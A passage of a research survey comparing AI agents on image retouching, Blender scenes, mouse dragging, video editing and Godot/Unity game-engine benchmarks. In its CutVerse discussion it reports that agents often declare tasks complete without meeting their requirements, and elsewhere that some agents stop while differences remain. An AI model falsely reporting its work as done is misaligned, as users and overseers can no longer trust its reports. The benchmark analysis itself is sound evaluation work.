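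Those results are now out of date. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4 on *BLINK* in January 2026, with GPT-5 at 66.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 64.8. Wizwand collects scores from elsewhere, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that models have improved a lot and that models released within months of one another differ widely.

A newer test, *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), comes closer to what a retoucher does. It showed models two similar images and asked them to pick the true difference from four statements, one of which was always that nothing had changed. Some pairs differed in colour or brightness across the whole image, and others in noise or texture. On these four kinds of change, Kimi K2.5 scored 88.8% and Grok 4.3 scored 40.7%. Three small open models scored between 8.7% and 33.3%, mostly because they answered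 that nothing had changed. Every pair did contain a change, so guessing at random among the other three statements would have scored 33.3% on average.

Kimi's score doesn't necessarily conflict with the *GoldiBench* results, because the two tests require different things. In *VDiff-Bench*, a model can earn full marks by recognising that the second picture is warmer. To pass a *GoldiBench* task, it would also need to know how much warmer, and what temperature setting produces that change in the photograph. Yang and colleagues did not test Kimi K2.5, so nobody knows whether its better ability to compare images would help it on *GoldiBench*.

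People still did much better than models on *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), a set of 13,000 questions about nearly identical images. The best models, from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, trailed people by more than 30 points on differences of position, timing and viewpoint. Overlaying the two images, arranging them in a grid or asking the model to reason step by step helped only a little. Similarly, the difference map in *GoldiBench*, which presented the same visual evidence in another form, didn't help the open models.

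### Judging a 3D scene

Position and viewpoint matter most in 3D work. To move a chair, an agent has to work out from flat pictures how far the chair should travel along each of three axes. *GoldiBench*'s Blender tasks avoid much of this difficulty because they change exposure, lighting, fog and ground colour without moving any objects. *SceneActBench* (2026) argues that acting on a scene is a stronger test of 3D understanding than describing it.

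*BlenderGym* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the test that most later work builds on. It has 245 pairs of start and goal scenes, covering object placement, lighting, materials, geometry and blend shapes (sliders that reshape an object, such as one that opens a character's mouth). The model received renders of both scenes and edited a Python script to turn the first into the second. It wrote four candidate edits, compared their renders in pairs to choose the one closest to the goal, and repeated this three times. The 13 models tested still did badly, partly because they missed subtle differences between the renders. The same model wrote and chose the edits, so if it missed a difference when editing, it probably missed it when choosing too.

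*BlenderFORGE* (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, on 200 test tasks for each of four kinds of edit. GPT-5.2 was best at placing objects, removing at least half of the placement error in 63% of tasks and at least nine tenths in 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% and 10%. Agents did better at lighting, where GPT-5.2 cut the average pixel difference from the goal by about 85%. By the same measure, Gemini 3 Pro's material edits left scenes further from the goal than no edit would have. Agents often failed to turn what they saw in several camera views into a movement in the scene's coordinates. As the conversation grew, some lost track of the goal or stopped while visible differences remained, much as the agents in *GoldiBench* did.

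Stronger models do better at whole scenes but still leave errors. *BlenderWorld* (2026) tested 13 agents on 223 tasks, some with reference images or videos and others with only a written request. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 79.9, but met every criterion on only 42.2% of tasks. Each task had about 12 criteria, and an agent that met each one 93% of the time, independently, would meet all 12 on about 42% of tasks. The agents' errors included distorted shapes, objects that didn't touch as they should, and scenes that looked inconsistent from one view to the next.

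Some systems now make checking part of the procedure. In *Thinking in Blender* (2026), the model rebuilds a scene from a photograph in stages. At each stage, a generator writes code, and a verifier looks at the render and either requests a revision or moves on. BlenderBench, a test introduced in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), also rewards repeated inspection, with tasks that require moving the camera or making several dependent edits. The agent in that study improved on its baseline by 187.5%, but GPT-4o assigned the scores, and *SimWorlds* (2026) lists only 27 tasks in BlenderBench. Judge models often accept an edit of the wrong strength, so the result is weak evidence that the agent had learned to judge how strong an edit should be.

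### Training a model to judge amounts

If larger models barely improve at this, training them directly on it might work better. Examples with known answers are hard to find, so *BlenderFORGE* creates them. Software changes a finished scene, for instance by moving a table or dimming a lamp, to produce a start and a goal that differ in a known way. A small model first imitates recorded attempts by GPT-5.2. It then makes its own attempts, and reinforcement learning favours those that bring the scene measurably closer to the goal.

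After this training, Qwen3.5-9B removed at least half of the placement error in 40% of tasks, up from 3%. Among the 15 untrained models, only GPT-5.2 was better at placement. In lighting, the trained model's average pixel difference was close to GPT-5.2's. The improvement partly carried over to *BlenderGym*, where the same measure of placement rose from 20% to 36%. Reinforcement learning didn't always help. It lowered the placement result of a similar 8B model from 24% to 21% when that model had previously learned only from GPT-5.2's attempts. It raised the result only when the model had also practised on general material, such as coding problems and questions about which of two scenes was closer to a goal.

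Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained *JarvisArt* to retouch photographs by choosing among more than 200 tools in Adobe Lightroom. They used worked examples of reasoning about an edit, then reinforcement learning adapted to retouching. *MonetGPT* (Dutt, Ceylan and Mitra, 2025) uses puzzles to improve a model's retouching. Both systems have to choose operations and their values. Yang and colleagues note that *GoldiBench* measures how well an agent chooses those values, but neither system was among the 25 models they tested. Testing them could show whether training on photographs produces the kind of gain that *BlenderFORGE* found in 3D scenes.

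### Have people tried the same edits?

Nobody has given *GoldiBench*'s tasks to people. Yang and colleagues collected 160 real darktable edits from a forum where photographers share their settings. With tools only, nine models passed 2.5% of these and 2.3% of the generated tasks, so the two sets are about equally hard for models. We still don't know how often a photographer would hit a given target, because the forum users were making pictures they liked, not trying to match one.

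*BlenderGym* does have a human comparison. Gu and colleagues gave about a fifth of the tasks to ten average Blender users, who had at most eight minutes for each, roughly the time a model took. The users came closer to the goal than any model in every category. The best model's average pixel difference from the goal was about 26 times the users' in object placement, but only about twice theirs in lighting. Lighting is the category most like a *GoldiBench* edit, and the users fell well short of a perfect match there too.

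Those models date from 2024, and newer results on the same benchmark suggest that the lighting gap has narrowed. On a common scale, the average lighting difference was 12.4 for the people, 24.1 for GPT-4o and 19.0 for the trained Qwen3.5-9B in *BlenderFORGE*. The trained model's placement difference was still 8.4, compared with 0.4 for the people. The comparison is approximate because the people did only some of the tasks and the two studies used different set-ups.

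An expert with a live preview would probably pass far more than 33% of *GoldiBench*'s tools-only tasks, but a beginner might not. The *BlenderGym* lighting results give some reason to doubt that the expert would come near 100% under such a strict rule. A fair trial would give retouchers and beginners the same start image, target and tools, with a time limit, and score their edits by the same formula.

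## Can models drag, hold and time their actions as a hand does?

Models can often drag a file into a folder, but they do badly at exact drags, curved strokes and gestures that combine the keyboard with the mouse. The most recent test of dragging alone, from June 2026, included no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so newer models may do better.

### What an agent can ask the mouse to do

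The harness accepts only actions from a fixed list, which limits the movements an agent can make. *CutVerse*, a media-editing benchmark by Hu and colleagues, defines a typical list of 12. The agent can move the pointer, click, drag to a point, scroll, type text, press a key, press a shortcut, hold down a key or release a key. It can also wait, declare the task done or give up. OSWorld's list, which *SCUBA* (2025) reuses for tasks in Salesforce's business software, adds separate commands for pressing and releasing the mouse button and lets the agent set how many seconds a movement takes.

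These lists work well for buttons and text fields but poorly for much of what an editor does by hand. A drag to a point moves the pointer in a straight line. To paint a curve, the agent has to press the button, move through a series of points and release, and it usually plans all the points in advance. If it draws a circle with a radius of 200 pixels using 12 points, the line is up to 7 pixels off the true curve. With 36 points, the error is below 1 pixel. OpenAI's drag action can follow a path without separate commands, but the agent still has to supply the points. Neither list includes pen pressure, which illustrators use to vary the width of a stroke.

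An agent that drags to a point must also choose that point before the drag begins, so it can't move a slider while watching the image and stop when the image looks right.

Other gestures need a key and the mouse together. In FreeCAD, a free program for designing mechanical parts, rotating the view can require holding Shift while dragging with the right mouse button (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *CADWorld*). The agent has to press Shift, press the button, move the mouse, release the button and release Shift, in that order. A shortcut command doesn't work because it releases the keys immediately.

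Timing is even harder. A person editing video to music may let the video play and press a key on each beat. An agent can press the same key, but it has no action for pressing it when the playhead reaches the beat.

### How long an agent goes without looking

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on ordinary desktop tasks. In a typical set-up, 2 to 3 seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, while the harness carries out the action, the application responds and the image crosses a network. The model takes much longer. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 batches of actions per task, so it saw the results of its actions about once every 15 seconds. The environment accounted for only about 2 of those seconds.

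At that pace, a model would take 75 seconds to hold a slider, look five times and let go, while a person needs a second or two.

A delay between screenshot and action only slows an agent editing a still photograph, because the picture doesn't change. During video playback, the delay also makes the agent miss the frame it saw. If 15 seconds pass between the screenshot and the keystroke, a video at 25 frames a second has advanced 375 frames. A script could press the key after a set number of seconds, but it would need the exact time playback began.

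A faster harness doesn't solve this. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action. The environment's share of the time per task fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. Some screenshots arrived before the application had redrawn its window. In one run, Astra opened a Save As dialog, received a screenshot without the dialog, and 5.8 seconds later asked for another.

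Agents save time by sending several actions before looking at the screen again. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per response at a higher reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183. Sending several actions at once makes more sense for filling in a dialog than for painting a brush stroke, where the second half depends on how the first half turned out.

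### Making an exact cut in a one-hour video

If a one-hour video fills a timeline 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2.4 seconds (3,600 ÷ 1,500), or 60 frames at 25 frames a second. Even a click on the right pixel can't select a single frame, so the agent has to zoom in first.

For each frame to have its own pixel, the timeline can show at most 1,500 frames, or one minute of video. If the harness shrinks a 4K screenshot to a third of its width, a frame needs about 3 screen pixels to occupy one pixel in the image the model receives, so the timeline can show only 20 seconds. To place a cut in an hour-long video, the agent must first find the right 20 seconds.

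An experienced editor would probably click near the right place, zoom in with a shortcut, step through the frames with the arrow keys and press another key to cut. Typing a timecode is quicker if the editor knows it. Neither method involves a drag. The experts recorded for *CutVerse* also preferred keys in timeline tasks, where key presses made up 36% of their actions, slightly more than clicks, and drags made up 19%.

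Zooming in also hides the rest of the project. In one *CutVerse* run, an agent was looking at a small part of the timeline and acted as though clips were missing. It dragged them in again and left duplicates.

### What CutVerse found

Hu and colleagues published *CutVerse* in May 2026. They describe its 186 tasks as covering seven applications, including Premiere Pro, After Effects, Photoshop and DaVinci Resolve. Ten professional creators recorded themselves doing the tasks. The recordings average 18.7 steps, and the longest has 239.

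Each agent worked in a Windows virtual machine that started from the same saved state as the expert's. It received the task, the current screenshot and a few earlier screenshots with their actions, but no step-by-step instructions. The researchers divided the tasks into milestones, such as opening a panel or setting a slider to a given value. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions about the screenshots to decide whether the agent had reached each milestone. Professional creators agreed with the judges on 98–99% of 300 runs.

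The table shows how often the three best of the five models completed the tasks, the average number of steps experts took, and the share of expert actions that were drags. Masking means outlining part of a picture so that an edit affects only that part, and tracking makes the outline follow a moving object.

| Task type | Expert steps | Expert drags | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | EvoCUA-32B |
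|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative workflow | 10.0 | 18% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Export and delivery | 15.4 | 8% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Launch and setup | 7.6 | 7% or less | 93% | 97% | 77% |
| Preview and checking | 5.5 | 14% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Importing and managing files | 20.8 | 18% | 72% | 67% | 46% |
| Timeline editing | 23.7 | 19% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Effects and visual tuning | 20.3 | 20% | 59% | 48% | 31% |
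| Audio and rhythm editing | 26.0 | 11% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Masking and tracking | 25.4 | 25% | 29% | 38% | 24% |

Failure rates followed the number of steps in a task more closely than the share of those steps that were drags. Masking and tracking needed the most dragging and had the lowest success rates, but audio tasks were nearly as hard as masking and involved relatively few drags. Agents did fairly well at importing files, even though experts dragged about as often there as in timeline editing. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make any kind of error, so these results don't show how much of the difficulty came from dragging.

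Results also varied by application. In JianYing, a video editor, Claude completed 75% of the tasks and Gemini 73%. In Premiere Pro, Claude completed 64% and Gemini 66%. Both completed 58% in Photoshop, where tasks took experts an average of 42.6 steps. In After Effects, an animation and visual effects program, Claude completed 58% and Gemini 50%.

### How the agents went wrong

Hu and colleagues describe four common failures, including misread tools and missed targets. Agents recognised familiar icons and buttons with text labels, but often misread the unlabelled tools specific to editing. They also missed small targets, such as an exact point on a timeline or a spot on the canvas.

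Agents seldom zoomed out to check the whole project, so they duplicated clips. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to zoom out partly to the controls, because zooming out often requires using a key and the mouse together.

The last failure was that the agent often repeated an action that had produced no obvious change in the next screenshot, and could get stuck in a loop. People also click an unresponsive button again, but they usually try something else after a few clicks.

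### Figures that don't agree

Hu and colleagues report a task success rate of 36.0% in the abstract of *CutVerse*, but their main table gives overall rates of 68.3% for Claude and 67.2% for Gemini. They don't explain the difference. The 36.0% probably covers core editing but not jobs such as launching software and exporting files, because it matches the mean of the five models' averages on the last four task types in the table.

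The overall rates may also be too high. An appendix lists how far each model's completion rate exceeds a stricter measure of accuracy. Subtracting that gap leaves 57% for Claude and 58% for Gemini. Hu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents often declare a task complete when they haven't met its exact requirements.

Some rates for whole tasks are higher than the rates for their milestones. Gemini completed 65% of timeline tasks but only 54% of timeline milestones. This can happen even if missing one milestone fails a task, when the milestones are pooled across tasks. For example, an agent that passes a task with one milestone and misses all nine in another has completed half the tasks but only a tenth of the milestones.

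Pooling can't explain the audio results, though. The rates there are consistent with Claude passing 13 of 14 milestones but only 2 of 6 tasks, and one missed milestone shouldn't cause four tasks to fail. Perhaps the researchers sorted tasks and milestones into types separately, but they don't say so.

The number of tasks in each type is uncertain too. Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 23 audio tasks and 10 masking tasks, but the success rates fit 6 audio tasks and 21 masking tasks. If the counts are 6 and 21, Gemini leads Claude by one task in audio and two in masking, so neither lead means much. The perfect scores on generative workflows may come from a single task.

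### Testing a single drag

Long editing tasks combine dragging with planning and icon recognition, but *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) tested dragging alone. A model received one still screenshot and an instruction, such as to make a shape 30% wider, and returned the drag's start and end points. Because nothing on the screen moved and the model only had to give two points, neither delay nor a missing action could cause a failure.

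The private test set has 250 examples of each of four kinds of drag:

| Model | Sliders | Spreadsheet cells | Highlighting text | Resizing and rotating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 37.2% | 7.6% | 8.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.6% | 28.0% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| The same Qwen model after training on drags | 62.8% | 13.2% | 33.2% | 32.0% | 35.3% |

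Bout and colleagues took the correct handle positions for the training examples from the programs that draw the slides and web pages, so nobody had to label them by hand. This produced 3.5 million examples on 286,000 screenshots. Training on them raised the Qwen model's score by 33 points without making the model larger.

Many of the remaining errors were small. When Bout and colleagues enlarged the target area for resizing and rotating to 10% and then 15% of the slide's dimensions, the trained model's score in that category rose from 32% to 47% and then 57%. Such errors might not matter in a rough layout, but they would in a poster where the edges have to line up.

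The test probably makes the untrained models look somewhat worse than they are. Someone rotating a shape can release the mouse anywhere along a line from the shape's centre and get the same angle, but *DragOn* accepts only a small box on that line. The training examples follow the same rule, which the other models had no way of learning. Bout and colleagues work at H Company, which makes one of the other models in the test, and they ran the Claude models without extended reasoning.

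*Beyond Clicking* (2026) similarly reports that training models on its 161,000 examples of selecting text by dragging made them substantially better at that task without reducing their accuracy at clicking.

### Generating a path instead of an endpoint

In *ShowUI-π*, Hu, Lin and Shou (2025) trained a model to move the pointer continuously. Every action is a sequence of positions, each with the mouse button down or up, so a click is a drag with no movement. The model has 450 million parameters, far fewer than the leading general models.

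The model learns to produce paths by flow matching, which roboticists also use. It starts from random pointer positions and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible path for the instruction and the current screen. In the preferred setting, it predicts 20 positions, carries out one, looks at the screen again and predicts again. Training weights errors at the start and end of a path ten times as heavily as those in the middle, and penalises movement in the wrong direction.

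Hu, Lin and Shou trained it on 20,000 drags and tested it on 505 tasks in five areas. Their screen recordings averaged 9.6 seconds, shorter than the time between Astra's looks at the screen in the desktop tests.

| Task | ShowUI-π | Best of nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging files | 13.1% | 99.0% |
| Moving and rotating objects in PowerPoint | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Dragging clips and effects in Premiere Pro | 8.6% | 6.9% |
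| Solving captcha puzzles | 55.9% | 8.9% |
| Handwriting | 34.3% | 3.0% |

Ordinary agents did very well when a straight line from one point to another was enough, but almost always failed when the path mattered. *ShowUI-π* did better than they did when the path mattered and worse when a straight line was enough. It scored 27.0% overall, against 22.2% for the next best, Gemini 2.5's computer-use model. Despite its higher average, it would be a poor choice for moving files. No model did well in Premiere Pro.

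The comparison favours *ShowUI-π* in several ways. It had trained on the kinds of task being tested, and the other models got at most three actions each. Gemini kept trying to open a browser when asked to write by hand, and OpenAI's Operator refused the captchas. The test environment also matched each movement to a recorded drag and showed the next recorded image, so a model that took a good but unusual route could fail.

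A second experiment is more convincing because Hu, Lin and Shou kept the underlying model and training data the same and changed only how the model produced movements. Only 0.4% of its predicted endpoints were accurate when it wrote its actions as text, compared with 78.6% when it used flow matching. The test gave the model the correct position before each prediction, so errors couldn't build up as they would in use.

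When the model moved through five positions between looks instead of one, its average distance from the correct path grew from 159 pixels to 205. The accuracy of its endpoints hardly changed, so looking often seems to matter more for drawing a line than for reaching a target.

### Is the model, the action list or the delay to blame?

The model is the main limit on exact straight drags. Neither delay nor the action list can explain the low scores in *DragOn*, and training raised those scores a great deal.

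Models also seem to be the problem when a gesture needs a held key. Dong and colleagues gave agents in *CADWorld* separate commands for holding keys and mouse buttons, but the agents often kept clicking when they should have held a key and a mouse button together. The best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 17.5% of the 200 FreeCAD tasks, while one expert completed 87.0%. Trouble with gestures explains only part of that gap, since GPT-5.4 produced no output file in 36.5% of its runs.

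*CutVerse* is weaker evidence about held keys than it could have been, because its agents had different action lists. Gemini and EvoCUA could hold a key during a drag. Claude couldn't, even though Anthropic's computer-use tool includes that action. Claude still did better than EvoCUA at masking, so having the command is not enough on its own, but Claude's score might have been higher with a fuller list.

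Curved strokes are the strongest argument for changing how agents describe their actions. A general model with separate press, move and release commands can draw a curve if it works out enough points, but it could do so more easily if its harness let it pass the stroke to a small model like *ShowUI-π*. Hu, Lin and Shou propose future work that combines *ShowUI-π* with a model that plans in text.

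Delay matters less in most editing software, because the software waits for the user's next action. An agent can pause a video and step to the right frame, or change a slider and then inspect the result. It can't do this when timing is part of the work. To test whether a jump feels right in Unity, a game developer presses Play and then has to press the jump button while the character is running. An agent that takes 15 seconds to respond would press it after the character had already fallen into the pit.

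## In game engines and creative suites, should agents use the screen or code?

Agents should do most game-engine work in code, because a game project consists largely of text files and settings that a model can change directly. In November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol met on average 72% of the requirements in a set of Unity tasks when it worked in code, and 23% when it could use only the screen. In creative suites, the better method varies more, because code may control only some of an application's functions.

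### Three ways to move a crate

Developers build a game in an engine such as Unity, Unreal or Godot, which is free and used by many researchers. The game's pictures, 3D models and sounds are its assets. A scene, such as a level or a menu, arranges them as a tree of objects, which Godot calls nodes. A crate might be a node with two others beneath it, one for the box that players see and one for the invisible shape that the engine uses to detect collisions. When the developer presses Play, the engine loads the scene, runs the scripts attached to its nodes and calculates the physics. A crate that looked right in the editor can then drop through the floor because its collision shape is missing.

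Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a particular crate in Godot two metres to the right. If the agent works through the screen, it finds the crate in the 3D view, clicks on it, and either drags a coloured arrow or types a new position into the crate's settings panel. It has to identify the right crate in a 2D image, where another crate may be in front of it.

In the code channel, the agent can edit the scene file, which Godot stores as text. The crate's entry might contain this line:

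`transform = Transform3D(1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 0, -2)`

The first nine numbers describe the crate's rotation and scale, and the last three give its position. Changing the 4 to a 6 moves the crate two metres along the horizontal x axis. The agent can make this change without seeing the crate, but it needs to know that x runs to the player's right and that there isn't already a shelf in that spot.

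The agent can also call a function that the running editor offers, usually through MCP. It passes the crate's name and new position, the editor moves the crate, and the agent receives a result, such as an error if no crate has that name. This still uses the code channel, but the editor makes the change, whereas a careless edit to the scene file can stop the scene from opening.

### Small jobs in Godot

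*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turned Godot tutorials into 333 tasks, such as adding a minimap or a walking animation. Each agent received a project folder and an instruction, and worked only through files and commands. Tests inside Godot then checked the result, for instance whether the right animation was playing or an object was in the camera's view. The benchmark was first published in February 2026, and the scores here come from a later version that includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

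The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro with extra visual feedback, completed 53.8% of the tasks. Across eight agents, the average was 51.4% for gameplay logic, 38.4% for 3D graphics, 33.0% for 2D graphics and 32.0% for user interfaces.

Agents working in code still had to understand pictures. A 2D character's movements often come from a single image containing dozens of small drawings, and agents frequently chose the wrong ones, such as walking poses for an attack. They also put nodes in the wrong part of the tree, or left out the signals that nodes use to notify one another of events such as collisions.

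### Whole games in Godot

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on a bigger job, building complete 2D games that range from platformers to visual novels. In each of the 140 tasks, the agent receives a description of a game and returns a Godot project, along with a list of timed key presses and mouse movements that demonstrate the game. Software then launches the game and replays the inputs.

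This avoids part of the delay problem. The agent can schedule a press of the jump key for 2.4 seconds after the start, but it still can't react to anything unexpected while the game is running.

GPT-5.5 scored two frames per second of the replay against a list of requirements that the agents never saw. The game's art and the depth of its content each counted for 35% of the score, and its mechanics and the clarity of its visual feedback each counted for 15%.

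Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 41.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 39.5% and Kimi K2.6 with 30.7%. All three did best on mechanics (55% for Opus 4.7) and worst on art and presentation (37% for Opus 4.7). The agents could usually make a working game, but it tended to be short and look unfinished.

The scores have some weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 2.2%, largely because it often failed to supply a usable demonstration, which has little to do with making games. GPT-5.5, the judge, also scored its own games. In a small check on three kinds of game made by Kimi K2.6, people gave an average score of 22.7% and the judge gave 26.0%, with higher scores than people gave for content and art. Frames half a second apart also may not show a flicker or stutter that a player would notice.

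### 3D projects in Unity

*UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the newest and most detailed of the three tests. Most of the team works at Unity China, which would benefit from results that favor tools built for its engine. They wrote 77 tasks, each with an existing Unity project and a list of requirements, and 1,178 hidden tests. Some tests inspect the saved scene, and others run the game to check its physics, animation or interface. A task's score is the share of its tests that pass, so an agent gets partial credit if, for example, a jump works but the landing doesn't.

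The researchers tested 32 combinations of model and harness, with one attempt per task and a limit of one hour. The average score was 57.7%, ranging from 81% on easy tasks to 35% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, scored highest with 72.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with 71.8%. The 21 models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September.

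Agents did worst at scene construction, where the average was 44% and the best agent reached 67%. The average for particles and shaders, which control effects such as smoke and the look of surfaces, was 71%. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues point out that tasks in the easier categories often need a change to one script or setting, while scene construction requires many connected objects to be in the right places.

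Stronger and weaker agents also failed differently. In Antigravity, Google's harness, 43% of failed tests came from missing or incomplete work and 10% from wrong positions, sizes or other numbers. In Grok Build, which did much better overall, the shares were 18% and 37%. Only about 2% of all runs failed because the code would not compile. A good agent creates an object but may put it in the wrong place, and looking at the scene ought to reveal that error.

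### Do agents need to look at the scene?

Screenshots and other visual tools made up less than 8% of the Unity agents' calls in every harness, and agents in four of the nine harnesses never captured a picture of the scene. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also repeated some runs without image input, without dedicated engine tools, or with agents required to use the mouse and screenshots as well as code.

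| Change | Model | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image input | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| No image input | Kimi K3 | Codely | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| No image input | Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| No engine tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codely | 62.3% | 56.5% |
| No engine tools | GLM 5.2 | Codely | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| No engine tools | Kimi K3 | Codely | 66.2% | 64.2% |
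| Screen use required | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Screen use required | GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 68.0% | 55.3% |
| Screen use required | GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 66.4% | 46.8% |

Agents without image input scored 1 to 2 points higher and finished three to four minutes sooner. The researchers say the Codex run may also have had its MCP tools off, so its result can't be attributed to images alone. The other two runs, both of Kimi K3, gained 1.5 and 1.9 points without images. Each of the 77 tasks is worth 1.3 points, and each agent had only one attempt, so gains this small don't show that images did harm, only that these agents did no worse without them.

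Chi and colleagues found that agents working in Godot did better with visual feedback. They gave agents an MCP tool that opens the editor and returns a screenshot, plus instructions for recording a video of the running game. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 28.8% to 34.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 50.1% to 53.8%.

But GPT-5.4's gain was unusually large. Of the 11 combinations of model and harness, eight improved with both kinds of feedback and three got slightly worse. The median change was a gain of 2.1 points. Feedback also raised GPT-5.4's costs, by up to 3.3 times, so some of its gain may have come from doing more work on each task.

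Video often helped agents more than editor screenshots did. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 36.9% of tasks with no feedback, 37.8% with editor screenshots and 43.2% with video. The editor doesn't show the player's view, and a single image can't show that an animation is broken.

These findings are compatible because the two teams changed different things. Chi and colleagues gave agents a new view of the game and told them how to get it, while Zhou, Yuan and colleagues removed images that the agents had barely used. The tasks also differ. An agent has to look at a sheet of drawings to choose attack poses from it, but it can read each object's position as text in a Unity scene file.

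Agents that check the rendered game more often don't always make better games. In *GameCraft-Bench*, Kimi K2.6 inspected the rendered game an average of 21 times per task, Opus 4.7 did so 14 times and GPT-5.5 about twice, yet GPT-5.5 scored 9 points higher than Kimi. Luo and colleagues conclude that these inspections help agents find faults, and describe a strategy game in which Kimi noticed and corrected misplaced units and missing highlights. But a model may inspect more because it makes more mistakes, and the researchers didn't run the same models without screenshots to test how much inspecting helps.

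Agents seem not to need vision for much of what Unity's hidden tests measure, and to use it poorly where it would help. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues suggest that agents can read most of the scene's state as text, and that models may struggle to get exact positions from an image. Agents in *GoldiBench* also rarely chose to look again, but the strongest improved a great deal when the harness made them compare their result with the target. A similar trial in Unity would naturally start with scene construction, and would make agents render the scene after each change and compare it with a reference picture.

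### Engine tools and mouse control in Unity

Codely is a harness made for Unity, and about half of the calls its agents make go to the engine. Removing its engine tools forced agents to reach the editor through shell commands and lowered the scores of all three models tested by 2 to 7 points. Runs without the tools ended 5 to 12 minutes sooner, so the agents weren't just doing the same work more slowly. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues think the tools help agents keep making progress.

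The rest of the harness can matter more than the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10 points higher in Codex than in Codely, even though it sent a much smaller share of its calls to the engine in Codex. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 39% in OpenCode, a general harness, and 65% in DeepSeek's own harness. Codely's agents also did worse at scene construction than agents in several general harnesses.

Requiring screen use on top of code made every model slower without improving its overall score. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.5 points overall but gained 11 on user-interface tasks, where the result is directly visible. The smaller models lost 13 and 20 points. They lost the most on easy tasks, probably because finding a menu is extra work when a short file edit would do.

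Two other harnesses, Agent S and UI-TARS, gave agents only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% in Agent S and 23% in UI-TARS, while Kimi K3 scored 5% and 9%. The two models had performed about equally well in the code harnesses they shared, so controlling the screen appears to be a separate skill. Even GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than 10% on hard tasks.

With UI-TARS, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58% in the physics category, where many tasks probably mainly involve typing values into a settings panel, but only 10% in scene construction. The screen tests also used third-party harnesses. Most models in the coding tests did better in their own company's harness, so a screen agent from OpenAI might have scored higher in Unity.

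### The same tasks through both channels

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) made a similar comparison outside Unity, testing agents in VS Code, a code editor. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 22% with only the screen and 50.7% with tools for editing files and running commands. The second score was slightly above that of an agent built specially for programming.

That gain is weak evidence about creative work, because the tasks mostly produce text. Each agent also had only 20 steps, which a screen agent can easily use up on scrolling and placing the cursor. On jobs that depend on VS Code's own features, such as changing its settings or renaming something throughout a project, the extra tools didn't help. The Claude model tested, which is now old, scored 40.0% without them and 38.3% with them.

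*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is the fairest comparison for creative software. It tested both kinds of agent on the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and final checks. Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Code agents could use only the ready-made commands in CLI-Anything, a collection of command-line tools for ordinary applications, and could not write their own scripts or edit the project files.

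The table gives the pass rates of the best screen agent, GPT-5.4, and the best code agent, GPT-5.5. In the last column, GPT-5.5 worked with commands that the researchers had repaired.

| Type of work | Screen | Code, original commands | Code, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design (GIMP, Krita, draw.io) | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Video and streaming (Shotcut, OBS) | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
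| Audio (Audacity, MuseScore) | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D (FreeCAD, CloudCompare) | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Games (Godot) | 84.2% | 100% | 100% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Average time per task | 456 s | 188 s | 163 s |

The overall figures understate how badly code agents did with the original commands, because GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of tasks on screen and 24.3% in code, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% on screen and 24.3% in code.

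Gaps in the commands caused most of this. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the final checks. In a sample of 80 failed code runs, 94% failed because a command was missing or didn't work as documented. In Audacity, for example, code agents couldn't reliably add chapter labels, which screen agents added through the menus.

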